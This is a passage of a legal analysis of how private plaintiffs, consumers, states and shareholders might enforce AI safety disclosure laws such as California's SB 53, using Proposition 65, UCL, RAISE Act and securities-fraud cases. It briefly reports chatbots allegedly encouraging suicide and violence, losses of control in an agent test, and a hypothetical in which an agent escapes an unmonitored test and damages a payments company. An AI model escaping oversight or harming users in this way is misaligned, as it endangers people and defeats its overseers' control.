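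Legislators could reduce this problem by copying Proposition 65's burden of proof. A developer that claimed in a published report to have run a test would have to produce the results if someone sued. An honest developer would already have the results and could show them to the court confidentially, while a dishonest one would have to settle, confess or forge them. People with no grounds for suspicion might sue just to see the results, so a court would still need some evidence before letting the case begin.

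The attorney general's right to take over would matter most in cases that the office now ignores. With a 60-day deadline, the Midas Project could have sued OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex if the office had not done so by about mid-April. The office would also have had to write a letter if it reviewed the evidence and found no merit in the claim. An attorney general could still protect a developer by filing a case and settling it cheaply, but would have to do so in public.

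Sixty days is a short time for the attorney general's office to assess a dispute over whether a model has long-range autonomy, but the office would have far fewer notices to read. Five thousand Proposition 65 notices a year is about 20 every working day, while there might be a few dozen notices a year against five large frontier developers.

The small number of developers would also make mass settlements less profitable. Firms that bring Proposition 65 claims can send nearly the same notice to hundreds of companies, many of them too small to fight. Large frontier developers can afford to fight, but they might still pay $50,000 to end a complaint about a missing paragraph. To discourage such complaints, legislators could give developers a short time to correct a harmless omission and deny legal fees to anyone who sued over an omission the developer had corrected. California already does something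 similar for four kinds of Proposition 65 claim. The trade groups that asked for a correction period in SB 53 might welcome this change.

If private plaintiffs received a quarter of the penalty, as they do under Proposition 65, a serious violation of SB 53 could bring them up to $250,000 plus legal fees, since the law's maximum penalty is $1 million. If private notices raised the chance of the maximum penalty for a missing framework from one in ten to one in two, the expected penalty would rise from $100,000 to $500,000. These probabilities are hypothetical. Private notices would barely change the chance of a penalty for a developer that reported a test it never ran.

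Private suits would also give developers a better constitutional argument against SB 53. The acrylamide case shows that a judge may count the threat of such suits as part of the burden on speech. A framework describes a company's own plans, so it is easier to defend as factual than a disputed cancer warning. A summary of catastrophic risk is harder to defend as factual because it involves predictions on which experts disagree.

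A bounty for insiders would need a different design. When a public prosecutor takes over a Proposition 65 claim, the prosecutor's office gets the quarter share, according to Legalfina's *Section § 25249.10*. The person who sent the notice can recover only costs and legal fees for helping with the case. That may be enough for someone who only did a few hours of research on websites. But an employee who reports that a test was made up may be risking a career, and the attorney general would be most likely to take over that kind of case. The False Claims Act's guaranteed share for informers would suit that employee better.

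## Consumer suits over AI safety statements

A customer who believed a false AI safety framework might be able to sue under ordinary consumer law. When California enacted SB 53, Lily Li, founder of the law firm Metaverse Law, told IAPP that consumers could use developers' disclosures as evidence of unfair or deceptive trade practices. Consumers must have lost something to sue over a false framework, whereas Proposition 65 lets people sue without any loss.

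### Lost money or property

Until 2004, California's UCL let anyone sue on the public's behalf. In 1998 an activist named Marc Kasky sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, without alleging that the statements had harmed him. The California Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2002, and Nike settled the next year by paying $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories. A watchdog that caught an AI developer lying about its tests would want to bring a similar suit.

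Some lawyers used this freedom to demand settlements from thousands of auto repair shops and restaurants over trivial violations. Voters responded in November 2004 with Proposition 64, which limited private UCL suits to people who have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The attorney general and other public prosecutors don't have to meet this condition.

The condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Kwikset sold locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." that contained some foreign parts. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that buyers had lost money if they wouldn't have bought the locks without the label, even if the locks worked as well as any others.

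A plaintiff who sues over a false statement must also have relied on it. Under *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), the statement must have been a substantial factor in the purchase, but it does not have to be the only one. In a class action, only the named plaintiffs have to prove reliance.

These rules prevent customers from suing over most breaches of SB 53. Customers cannot have relied on a framework that the developer never published, or on an incident report that would have gone confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services. People who use a chatbot for free will usually struggle to show that they lost money, so the likely plaintiffs are paying customers who read a false public statement.

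Advocacy groups may be better placed to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association spent staff time helping members deal with an insurer's policy on referrals. The California Supreme Court held that an organization can lose money or property by spending staff time if it was responding to a threat to its existing mission and wasn't just preparing to sue. The Midas Project could argue that it spent staff time warning the public about GPT-5.3-Codex, and it wouldn't need to have bought anything. The developer would reply that criticizing AI companies is the group's ordinary work. The four advocacy groups that sued five AI companies in November 2026 will probably need a similar argument.

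### Borrowing SB 53

A false framework could be fraudulent under the UCL, and the careless testing behind it could be unfair. The UCL also borrows violations of other laws, so the framework could be unlawful because it breaches SB 53.

California courts have long allowed plaintiffs to borrow laws that they could not enforce directly. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a company sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, which is a crime under a statute that gives private parties no right to sue. The California Supreme Court let the UCL claim proceed. It held that the missing private right didn't matter unless the legislature had actually barred such suits. (The company had lost nothing, so Proposition 64 would block its suit today.)

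*Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) concerned the federal Truth in Savings Act, which requires banks to disclose their fees to customers. Congress had repealed customers' right to sue under the act, and Bank of America argued that they couldn't use the UCL to recover that right. The court disagreed, partly because Congress had left in place a clause that preserved state laws consistent with the act.

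The court decided *Zhang v. Superior Court* on the same day. Yanting Zhang alleged her insurer had falsely advertised that it would pay claims promptly. An earlier decision had barred private suits under California's statute on unfair insurance practices, and the court confirmed that plaintiffs couldn't avoid that bar by relabeling the same claim as a UCL claim. But Zhang could sue over the alleged false advertising, because false advertising violates the UCL independently of the insurance statute.

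SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue for its civil penalty, but private UCL plaintiffs can't seek penalties, only restitution (a refund) and a court order. SB 53 also preserves rights and remedies under existing law, much like the clause in *Rose*. The CCPA, passed in 2018, expressly bars private suits under other laws based on its violations, so California legislators knew how to write such a ban and didn't include one in SB 53.

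A developer would argue that the legislature wanted a single enforcer, and that letting private plaintiffs obtain court orders to follow a framework would defeat this purpose. No court appears to have ruled on the question. The argument for borrowing looks stronger, because *Stop Youth Addiction* requires an actual bar, not an inference about what legislators wanted.

Even if a court found a bar, part of the case could still proceed under *Zhang*. A false claim that an outside firm had tested a model would be fraudulent regardless of SB 53. But a developer that quietly skipped a test promised in its framework might have said nothing false, so a suit over that would depend much more on borrowing from SB 53.

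SB 53's penalty clause leaves out smaller frontier developers, but a customer or the attorney general could also sue one of them under the UCL for lying about catastrophic risk. The UCL requires only that the practice be unlawful, and SB 53 makes such lies unlawful.

### A subscriber who read the framework

Suppose Dana, who lives in Sacramento, pays $20 a month for a chatbot. She chose it over a rival because the developer's framework promised that an outside firm would test every model for biological-weapons risk. The developer later reports that the firm tested the newest model. After Dana has paid for a year, a former employee reveals that the test never happened.

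Her first difficulty is evidence. Without the employee she would have had no case, because a plaintiff who alleges fraud must describe it in detail at the start. The promise is at least specific, which helps her because courts generally dismiss claims over vague boasts such as "safety is at the heart of what we do."

She can probably show reliance and a loss. She read the framework, it influenced her choice, and under *Kwikset* the $240 she spent counts as lost money even though the chatbot answered her questions well. The later report matters less unless she read it and kept paying because of it.

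Her contract may then keep her out of court. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms required American users to resolve disputes in private arbitration and to give up class actions, unless they opted out within 30 days. Google's general terms sent disputes to California courts. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a case about a $30 charge, the US Supreme Court held that federal law generally requires courts to enforce class-action waivers in arbitration agreements. If Dana did not opt out in time, she would have to pursue her $240 alone. Few people would bother, though lawyers sometimes recruit thousands of customers to file individual claims at once.

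Arbitration clauses don't stop every claim related to a developer. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that it undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A federal judge refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the users' antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

*McGill v. Citibank* (2017) gives Dana another way around the clause. The California Supreme Court held that a contract can't make a customer give up the right to seek a public injunction in every forum. A public injunction is a court order that mainly protects the general public from future violations. An order to stop making false claims about safety tests fits that description well, though an order to refund Dana doesn't. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2019 that federal arbitration law doesn't override *McGill*, but later decisions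 have narrowed what counts as a public injunction. A judge might also make Dana finish arbitrating her refund before her request for an injunction can proceed.

If Dana avoids arbitration and brings a class action, the developer may try to move it to federal court, where she needs standing under the US Constitution. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) sets the current test. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 could sue over the false alerts, because the others had suffered no concrete harm.

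*TransUnion* also involved a disclosure claim. The company had mailed people their information in a format that broke the law. The court rejected that claim for everyone except Sergio Ramirez, who brought the case, partly because nothing showed that anyone else had opened the letters. Dana paid for something because of a false statement, which is a concrete financial harm. Subscribers who never opened the framework look more like the other people TransUnion mailed.

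The Ninth Circuit held in *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020) that a plaintiff in federal court can't get UCL restitution if ordinary damages would be an adequate remedy. Dana would probably add a claim for damages under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, a narrower California statute that also makes a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyers. That claim could help her win money, but it could also give the developer a reason to have her UCL refund claim dismissed. She might avoid this problem by limiting the class to California citizens and suing a California company, since such a case can usually stay in state court.

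An advocacy group would have even more reason to stay in state court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organization can't create federal standing just by spending money to oppose something. The staff time that satisfies the UCL may therefore not be enough in federal court. If a developer moves such a case to federal court and the judge finds no standing, the judge must send it back to state court rather than dismiss it.

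The amount at stake depends on how many people were exposed to the false promise and what the promise was worth to them. A court may subtract the value of the service from the price customers paid. In a California case over "light" cigarettes, smokers proved that the advertising was misleading but got no money, because they couldn't show how much less the cigarettes were worth than what they had paid. An appeals court upheld that result in 2015.

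The table assumes that the false promise made Dana's subscription either worthless or worth $1 a month less than she paid. All the numbers are invented.

| Who recovers | Full refund for a year | $1 a month for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Dana alone | $240 | $12 |
| 500 subscribers who read the framework | $120,000 | $6,000 |
| 1 million subscribers | $240 million | $12 million |

A full refund is unlikely, because the subscribers received a working chatbot. The 500 readers would then recover $6,000 between them, and no law firm would take the case for a percentage of that. Lawyers could sue on behalf of the million subscribers only if the developer had repeated the promise where nearly all of them would have seen it, such as on the payment page. Private suits therefore work much better against false claims in advertising than against false claims in a framework.

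Dana's best claim is probably for a court order. California's general law on fees can make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyers when a case brings a significant public benefit, so a lawyer might take Dana's case even with $12 at stake. The order could require the developer to correct its framework, a remedy that SB 53 doesn't expressly give the attorney general.

### The same subscriber in New York

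If Dana lived in New York, she would probably sue under section 349 of the General Business Law, which prohibits deceptive acts in business. She would have to show that the developer's conduct was aimed at consumers, was materially misleading and injured her. If her contract selected California law, she might have to use the UCL instead.

Section 349 gives her several advantages:

- She doesn't have to prove reliance, though the deception must have caused her injury.
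- She can recover her actual losses or $50, whichever is larger.
- If the developer deceived her willfully or knowingly, a judge can triple her actual damages, up to $1,000.
- A judge can make the developer pay her lawyers.

But New York is stricter about what counts as an injury. In *Small v. Lorillard Tobacco* (1999), smokers said they wouldn't have bought cigarettes if the companies hadn't hidden how addictive nicotine was. New York's highest court held that being deceived into a purchase isn't an injury in itself. California's highest court accepted almost the same argument twelve years later in *Kwikset*. In New York, Dana would need to show more, for example that the developer's reputation for safety let it charge a higher price. That would be difficult if the rival chatbot also cost $20 a month.

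Dana also gets less help from New York's RAISE Act. In *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), buyers of a furniture protection plan said the seller had broken a statute on maintenance contracts. The same court held that they couldn't use section 349 to enforce a statute that gave them no right to sue. Dana could still sue because the framework deceived her, but not simply because it violated the RAISE Act, so enforcement over a broken promise that deceived nobody would be left to the attorney general.

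If a million subscribers each recovered the $50 minimum in a class action, the developer would owe $50 million. New York courts don't normally allow class actions for minimum damages of this kind, but federal courts do, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Shady Grove v. Allstate* (2010). Plaintiffs bringing a New York class action would therefore want to be in federal court, but there, under *TransUnion*, every class member must show a concrete injury before recovering money.

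New York's FAIR Business Practices Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 and which took effect the following February, widened the gap between public and private enforcement. It lets the state's attorney general sue over unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones, while private plaintiffs still have to prove deception. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Attorney General Letitia James could therefore sue over dangerous experiments even if the developer had said nothing false about them.

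### Families and states against OpenAI

Private plaintiffs and attorneys general have both used existing law to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT. Most of the lawsuits concern conversations that allegedly encouraged suicide, violence or delusions. SB 53 doesn't cover harms on this scale, so the suits don't test its framework rules. But many of them accuse OpenAI of calling a dangerous product safe.

Private plaintiffs sued first. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the case as the first of its kind against the company. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and hadn't caused his death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

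Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026, more than nine months after the Raines sued. Eight others followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. By then private plaintiffs had filed dozens of cases, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

| | Families and users | States |
|---|---|---|
| First suit | August 2025 | June 2026 |
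| Main legal theories | Negligence, defective products, wrongful death | Deceptive and unfair business practices |
| Where the cases are | Many coordinated in San Francisco | Nine separate state courts |
| What they must connect to OpenAI | A particular death or injury | Misleading statements or harmful practices |

The nine-month delay is short compared with the seven years between the first Illinois and Texas suits over biometric data. The private cases seem to have drawn officials' attention early. Bloomberg Law reported in September 2025 that Bonta had discussed the Raine suit with Altman and other OpenAI leaders. The private suits may not have caused the later state cases, though, since the deaths and the news coverage could have prompted those cases on their own.

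### What the families have to prove

In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) addressed a petition to coordinate the ChatGPT cases. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court brought twelve of them together. The cases came from counties including Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs. Coordination lets one judge manage the early stages of all the cases, so plaintiffs' firms can share work without forming a class.

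By July there were about two dozen cases. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge the number could soon reach 50 or more. Another group of suits in October included one by the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026) expected these suits to join the coordinated cases.

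Few of these plaintiffs need the UCL to get into court, because a death or a psychiatric crisis is an injury under ordinary accident law. Some still use it. For example, the complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) adds a UCL claim to five claims about negligence and defective products. The UCL claim could support a court order, while the others could bring damages.

Several families also use criminal statutes in another way, through a rule called negligence per se. It lets a court presume carelessness if the defendant broke a law meant to prevent the kind of injury the plaintiff suffered. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), plaintiffs in four of the eight cases in the original request for coordination relied on this rule, all citing California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

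Victims of an AI catastrophe might use SB 53 in the same way. If a developer skipped a promised biological-weapons test and its model then helped someone make a weapon, the victims could argue that the developer had broken a law meant to prevent that harm. They would still have to show that skipping the test contributed to the harm. And they could sue only after the catastrophe, which a disclosure law is mainly meant to prevent.

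### Which claims have survived

The coordinated cases do not appear to have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI is liable. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (December 2026) reported that families did not yet know whether the company could be held legally responsible.

In a related federal case, Emily Lyons sued OpenAI in December 2025 over a murder-suicide allegedly linked to ChatGPT. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because a similar one was pending in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve hers, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) also reports that the state proceedings wouldn't settle all the claims. The ruling was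 procedural and did not decide whether Lyons's claims were valid.

Suits against other companies have gone further. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot service, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let claims over defective design and missing warnings proceed. The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits of those claims, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

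In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), a Los Angeles County Superior Court judge took a different approach. She rejected product liability claims because the platforms weren't "products" in the usual legal sense, but allowed negligence claims and a claim that Meta had fraudulently hidden the risks. If the San Francisco judge reasons the same way about ChatGPT, what OpenAI said and concealed about safety could matter more in the families' cases.

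OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a private suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In a suit over the same attack, a victim's widow argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A state suing over deception can avoid some of the dispute about causation. If OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise, the state doesn't have to prove that the false statement led to a particular shooting.

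### What discovery has revealed

Private discovery doesn't appear to have put much of OpenAI's internal safety work on the public record yet. The Raines' most powerful evidence was their son's conversations with ChatGPT, which they found on his phone. They also criticized an instruction that ChatGPT should assume users had good intentions, which OpenAI had published in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Even an accurate published safety document can therefore help private plaintiffs, because they can argue that the policy it describes was careless.

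Private plaintiffs can sometimes get evidence quickly through the courts. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep his account locked and give her lawyers his chat logs by April 17, eight days after she sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. But she could point to an immediate personal danger, which a subscriber like Dana couldn't do. Dana would also want test records, which are more sensitive to the developer than one man's chats.

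Discovery also burdens plaintiffs. In the Raine case, OpenAI asked the family for videos of Adam's memorial services and a list of attendees. A parent who expects such requests might decide not to sue, even with a strong case.

The eight states' October complaints also draw heavily on information that was already public. The states cite whistleblowers' warnings, OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and the company's pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, which they say it didn't keep. This suggests the states' main advantage so far has been their broader legal claims. In Bonta's separate case over Hugging Face, by contrast, his investigators obtained the count of more than 80 losses of control before he sued.

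### What the states want

Florida has sued OpenAI and Altman personally, alleging that they hid risks and suppressed internal warnings while assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The state wants damages for Floridians and an end to these practices, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office. The state is also investigating whether OpenAI committed a crime in connection with the Florida State University shooting.

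The eight later suits make a similar argument about false safety claims. Bernard and Hendrix report that the suits share lawyers and contain long identical passages. This spreads the cost across eight offices, and none would have to build a case against OpenAI from scratch. Some of the statements they challenge were aimed at ordinary users and parents, including the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, and far more people see an age rating than a frontier AI framework.

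New Mexico's case against Meta gives other states a profitable model to copy. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children. In August 2026 a judge added $567 million in other relief, for a total of $942 million. To reach that sum under SB 53, a court would have to find 942 violations and impose the maximum penalty for each. Meta's statements reached a huge audience and concerned harm to children, so the total is a poor guide to what an AI developer would pay for a false framework.

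Some of the eight states' requests go beyond any of the frontier AI laws. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* cites a Reuters report that the states want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models share human values. In a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, Iowa's attorney general is using consumer law to challenge the kind of frontier experiment that led to California's Hugging Face case.

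OpenAI responded to the October suits by pointing to its protections for teenagers and saying that no system is perfect (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). It also said that it wanted policies for the whole industry rather than for one company, and it later made a similar objection that Bonta had singled it out. A private arbitration clause does little to protect it from these states, because a contract between a company and its users doesn't bind an attorney general.

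Eight of the nine states that sued over ChatGPT, including Florida, have Republican attorneys general. Arizona's is a Democrat, like Bonta. The party divide is narrower than it appears from these suits. Forty-two states, led by New York's Democratic attorney general, are investigating OpenAI over product safety and privacy. A group that large must include many attorneys general from each party.

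## Shareholder suits over AI safety statements

A false safety framework may cost each subscriber only a few dollars, but investors can lose billions if the developer's share price falls when the falsehood is revealed. Federal securities law lets those investors sue, usually as a class, and SB 53's rule about who may collect its penalty doesn't affect these suits. Most rely on either the Securities Act of 1933, which covers companies that sell shares to the public, or the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which mainly covers later trading.

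### Fraud under Rule 10b-5

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market, issued Rule 10b-5 under section 10(b) of the 1934 act. It prohibits deception in connection with buying or selling securities. Neither the rule nor the section mentions private suits, but federal courts have allowed them since the 1940s. An investor who bought or sold shares must prove four main things:

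- **A false material statement.** The company said something untrue or misleading that a reasonable investor would consider important.
- **Intent.** The speaker knew that the statement was misleading or, in most courts, was reckless about it.
- **Reliance.** The investor relied on the statement.
- **Loss.** The investor lost money because the statement was false, and not for some other reason.

Reliance is much easier to prove in a shareholder suit than in a consumer case. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court reasoned that the price of a widely traded share reflects what the company has told the public, so anyone who buys at that price can be presumed to rely on the company's statements. Not having read the safety framework weakens a subscriber's claim but not necessarily a shareholder's. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement didn't affect the price.

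The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a company doesn't violate Rule 10b-5(b)'s ban on misleading statements merely by leaving something out, even if another regulation required it to disclose the information. The omission must make something the company did say misleading. A developer that never published a framework, or hid an accident from the state, might therefore have broken SB 53 without defrauding any investor.

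### Strict liability under Section 11

Before a company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement with the SEC that describes its business and risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if that document contained a material false statement or omitted a material fact that it had to include. They don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or, normally, that they relied on the false statement or omission.

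Investors can also sue the directors and the underwriters, the banks that manage the sale. Unlike the company, these defendants can escape liability by showing that they investigated the document with reasonable care. A bank selling a frontier developer's shares therefore has a reason to ask for test results before anyone sues. No outsider has a comparable reason to check a framework that the developer only posts on its website.

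But Section 11 covers fewer investors. They must show that they bought shares issued under the misleading registration statement, which is hard once other shares are also trading. Damages also depend on the offering price. Someone who paid $80 in the offering and still holds the shares when they are worth $70 can claim $10 a share, unless the company proves that something else caused the fall. If a scandal cuts the price from $100 to $88, the same investor can claim nothing, because the shares are still worth more than the $80 they paid.

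### What the 1995 reform act filters out

In the early 1990s, companies complained that lawyers sued whenever a share price fell and then used the cost of discovery to force a settlement. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which it passed over President Clinton's veto.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act requires a complaint to identify each misleading statement and explain why it was misleading. For a Rule 10b-5 claim, the complaint must also allege facts that create a "strong inference" of intent. The Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. A case can therefore continue if it is equally likely that executives lied and that nobody told them about a skipped safety test, but not if the innocent explanation is more likely.

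The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act requires courts, with few exceptions, to delay discovery until a complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Defendants can also avoid liability for statements too vague to matter to investors and for many predictions that came with meaningful warnings, although the act's protection for predictions doesn't cover initial public offerings.

An attorney general's work can give investors evidence before discovery begins. If a complaint like Bonta's against OpenAI revealed that a listed developer had hidden incidents, its shareholders could investigate and cite them. Some judges have also lifted the ban on discovery for documents a company had already given the government.

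Congress wanted large investors to control the cases instead of lawyers whose clients had little at stake, so the act presumes that the investor with the largest financial interest should lead the class. The law firm Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026) reports that institutional investors, such as pension funds, led 61 percent of the cases settled in the first half of 2026 that included a section 10(b) claim.

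### A listed developer breaks its promise

Anthropic's published framework for SB 53 covers risks such as cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and describes how the company tests models and responds to incidents. Suppose a publicly traded developer publishes a similar framework in January, promising that staff will monitor every test of an autonomous agent. In February it stops the monitoring to save money. In March it states in a published transparency report that it follows its framework, although its chief executive has read in an email that it does not.

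In September an agent escapes during a test and does $50 million of damage to a payments company. Reporters discover that nobody was watching the test. The developer's shares fall from $100 to $88 in a day.

SB 53 penalizes the developer for breaking the January promise, but Rule 10b-5 probably doesn't, because breaking a promise isn't fraud if the developer meant to keep it when making it. The investors' case would rest on the March statement, which was false from the start, and the email would be their best evidence of intent. They would first have to survive a motion to dismiss, probably without the email, unless an employee had told them about it.

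Next they would have to separate the effect of the lie from everything else that moved the price. Economists do this with an event study, which estimates how the share price would have moved that day without the news. If the whole market fell 2 percent and the share normally moves with it, the market accounts for $2 of the $12 drop, leaving $10 a share.

The developer might argue that $6 of that $10 reflected the accident itself, including the likely lawsuits and lost customers, and that only $4 reflected the discovery that it had lied about monitoring. The investors would answer that the lie concealed the risk of exactly this kind of accident, so all $10 should count. Courts differ on how far they accept the investors' argument.

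| Who lost money | What they lost | Claim at $4 a share | Claim at $10 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought 100 shares at $100 in May and kept them | $1,200 | $400 | $1,000 |
| Bought 100 shares at $100 in May, sold at $95 in August | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| Bought 100 shares the year before and kept them | $1,200 since the news | $0 | $0 |
| The payments company | $50 million | $0 | $0 |

The investor who sold in August gets nothing because the truth hadn't come out yet, so the lie inflated both the price she paid and the price she received. The long-term shareholder, who bought before the lie, also gets nothing. The payments company bought no shares, so it would have to sue for its damage under ordinary liability law.

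The 1995 act also limits damages if the share price recovers. The investor who paid $100 can't claim more than the difference between that price and the average price over the 90 days after the truth came out. If the average was $97, she could claim at most $3 a share. If it was $100 or more, she could claim nothing, even if the false statement was deliberate.

If investors had bought 200 million shares after the March statement and still held them in September, the total claim would be $800 million or $2 billion. According to Cooley, the median section 10(b) settlement in the first half of 2026 was 5.4 percent of estimated investor losses. At that rate, the developer and its insurers would pay about $43 million or $108 million, though large cases often settle for a smaller percentage. The maximum penalty under SB 53 for one false statement and one broken promise would be $2 million.

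These larger sums give the developer a good reason to care about what its shareholders think, but not necessarily about safety. Shareholders' claims depend on the share price, so they would have no claim if the agent had caused a billion dollars of damage to hospitals without affecting that price, but might have a huge one if it had hurt nobody and driven away a large customer. A broken promise that never leads to an accident or a leak will normally cost the developer nothing under Rule 10b-5.

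The company compensates people who bought shares at the wrong time, often through its insurance, so its current shareholders bear much of the cost. A pension fund that bought some shares in May and others the year before would partly be paying itself. Executives rarely pay much themselves, although a suit can damage their careers.

### AI cases so far

The number of AI-related securities class actions is rising, but there is no standard way to count them. For the first half of 2026, Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts 15, NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026) counts 18, and CRA's *Section 10(b) and Section 11 Filings and Settlements* (2026) counts only six. The Cornerstone and NERA totals each nearly match or exceed the same firm's count for all of 2025. Few of the cases concern catastrophic risk. Of Cornerstone's 15, seven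 involved developing AI and five involved data centers. *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (Shah, Riper and Nasta, 2026) sorts the allegations into exaggerated claims about AI, hidden risks or limitations, and algorithms that failed.

According to Cornerstone, AI suits made up 13 percent of the main types of filing in that half-year but accounted for $385 billion, or 73 percent, of the market value that companies lost when the alleged truth came out. Investors could recover far less than that, because the figure includes price drops that had nothing to do with fraud.

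At the current pace, plaintiffs will sue 4.4 percent of the companies listed on the main American exchanges in 2026. That is a higher rate of enforcement than under most of the laws discussed so far, but many of the suits fail and the rest take years.

| All securities class actions | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, of cases filed in the past ten years | 47% | CRA |
| Settled, of the same cases | 28% | CRA |
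| Still active | 25% | CRA |
| Median time to dismissal | 1.5 years | NERA, reported by Cooley |
| Median time to settlement | 3.7 years | NERA, reported by Cooley |
| Median settlement, first half of 2026 | $12.9 million to $20 million | CRA, NERA and Cornerstone |

Courts dismissed about 62 percent of the cases that are no longer active. AI cases don't seem to do better. Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, examined nine rulings on motions to dismiss AI-related cases filed between January 2023 and June 2025, and judges granted all nine motions at least in part. Trials are rare. Juries reached verdicts in three securities class actions in the first half of 2026, but no earlier year since 2009 had more than one trial. One jury found Elon Musk liable for statements about fake accounts on Twitter, and the other two sided with the defendants.

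In *D'Agostino v. Innodata*, investors alleged that a data company had rebranded itself as an AI business without changing what it did. The judge dismissed the case but let them try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm*. *Judge* (Mealey's, 2026) describes an April 2026 ruling, apparently in the same case, that the investor hadn't adequately alleged a falsehood, intent or a resulting loss.

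Plaintiffs do better with inside information. Dechert's *Securities and Derivative Litigation* describes a Connecticut case in which former employees said that the company's "health intelligence platform" had never existed. That case survived, as did a suit against GigaCloud. Daily Journal reports that the GigaCloud suit survived because the investors challenged specific factual claims about the company's use of AI and had specific evidence against those claims. A former safety researcher could provide similar evidence in a case about a made-up safety test.

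A developer's wording also matters. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) discusses a ruling in which claims over technical AI terms survived but claims over plain-English versions of the same statements didn't. The judge was apparently reluctant to decide so early in the case whether the technical terms were accurate. Phrases like "we believe" helped the defendant in another case, the software company GitLab. Both rulings give a developer's lawyers another reason to keep a framework vague.

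Some pending cases are much larger. A pension fund sued Microsoft in 2026, alleging that the company hid problems with its Copilot AI products and the strain that AI demand put on its cloud business (Levine 2026, *Microsoft AI Class Action Lawsuit*). That case is about growth and products, not safety.

The closest precedent for a shareholder suit over AI safety statements may be the one against Boeing. Investors allege that Boeing misled them about its commitment to safety after two fatal 737 MAX crashes and before a panel blew out of another of its planes in January 2024. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed a decision to let them sue as a class. Cornerstone reports that the investors' expert had listed possible ways to calculate damages without choosing one. He needed to explain how to measure how much the alleged lies had inflated the share price on any given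 day. Investors in a frontier developer would have similar trouble, because its share price may not move on the day it publishes a safety framework.

### Suing the board

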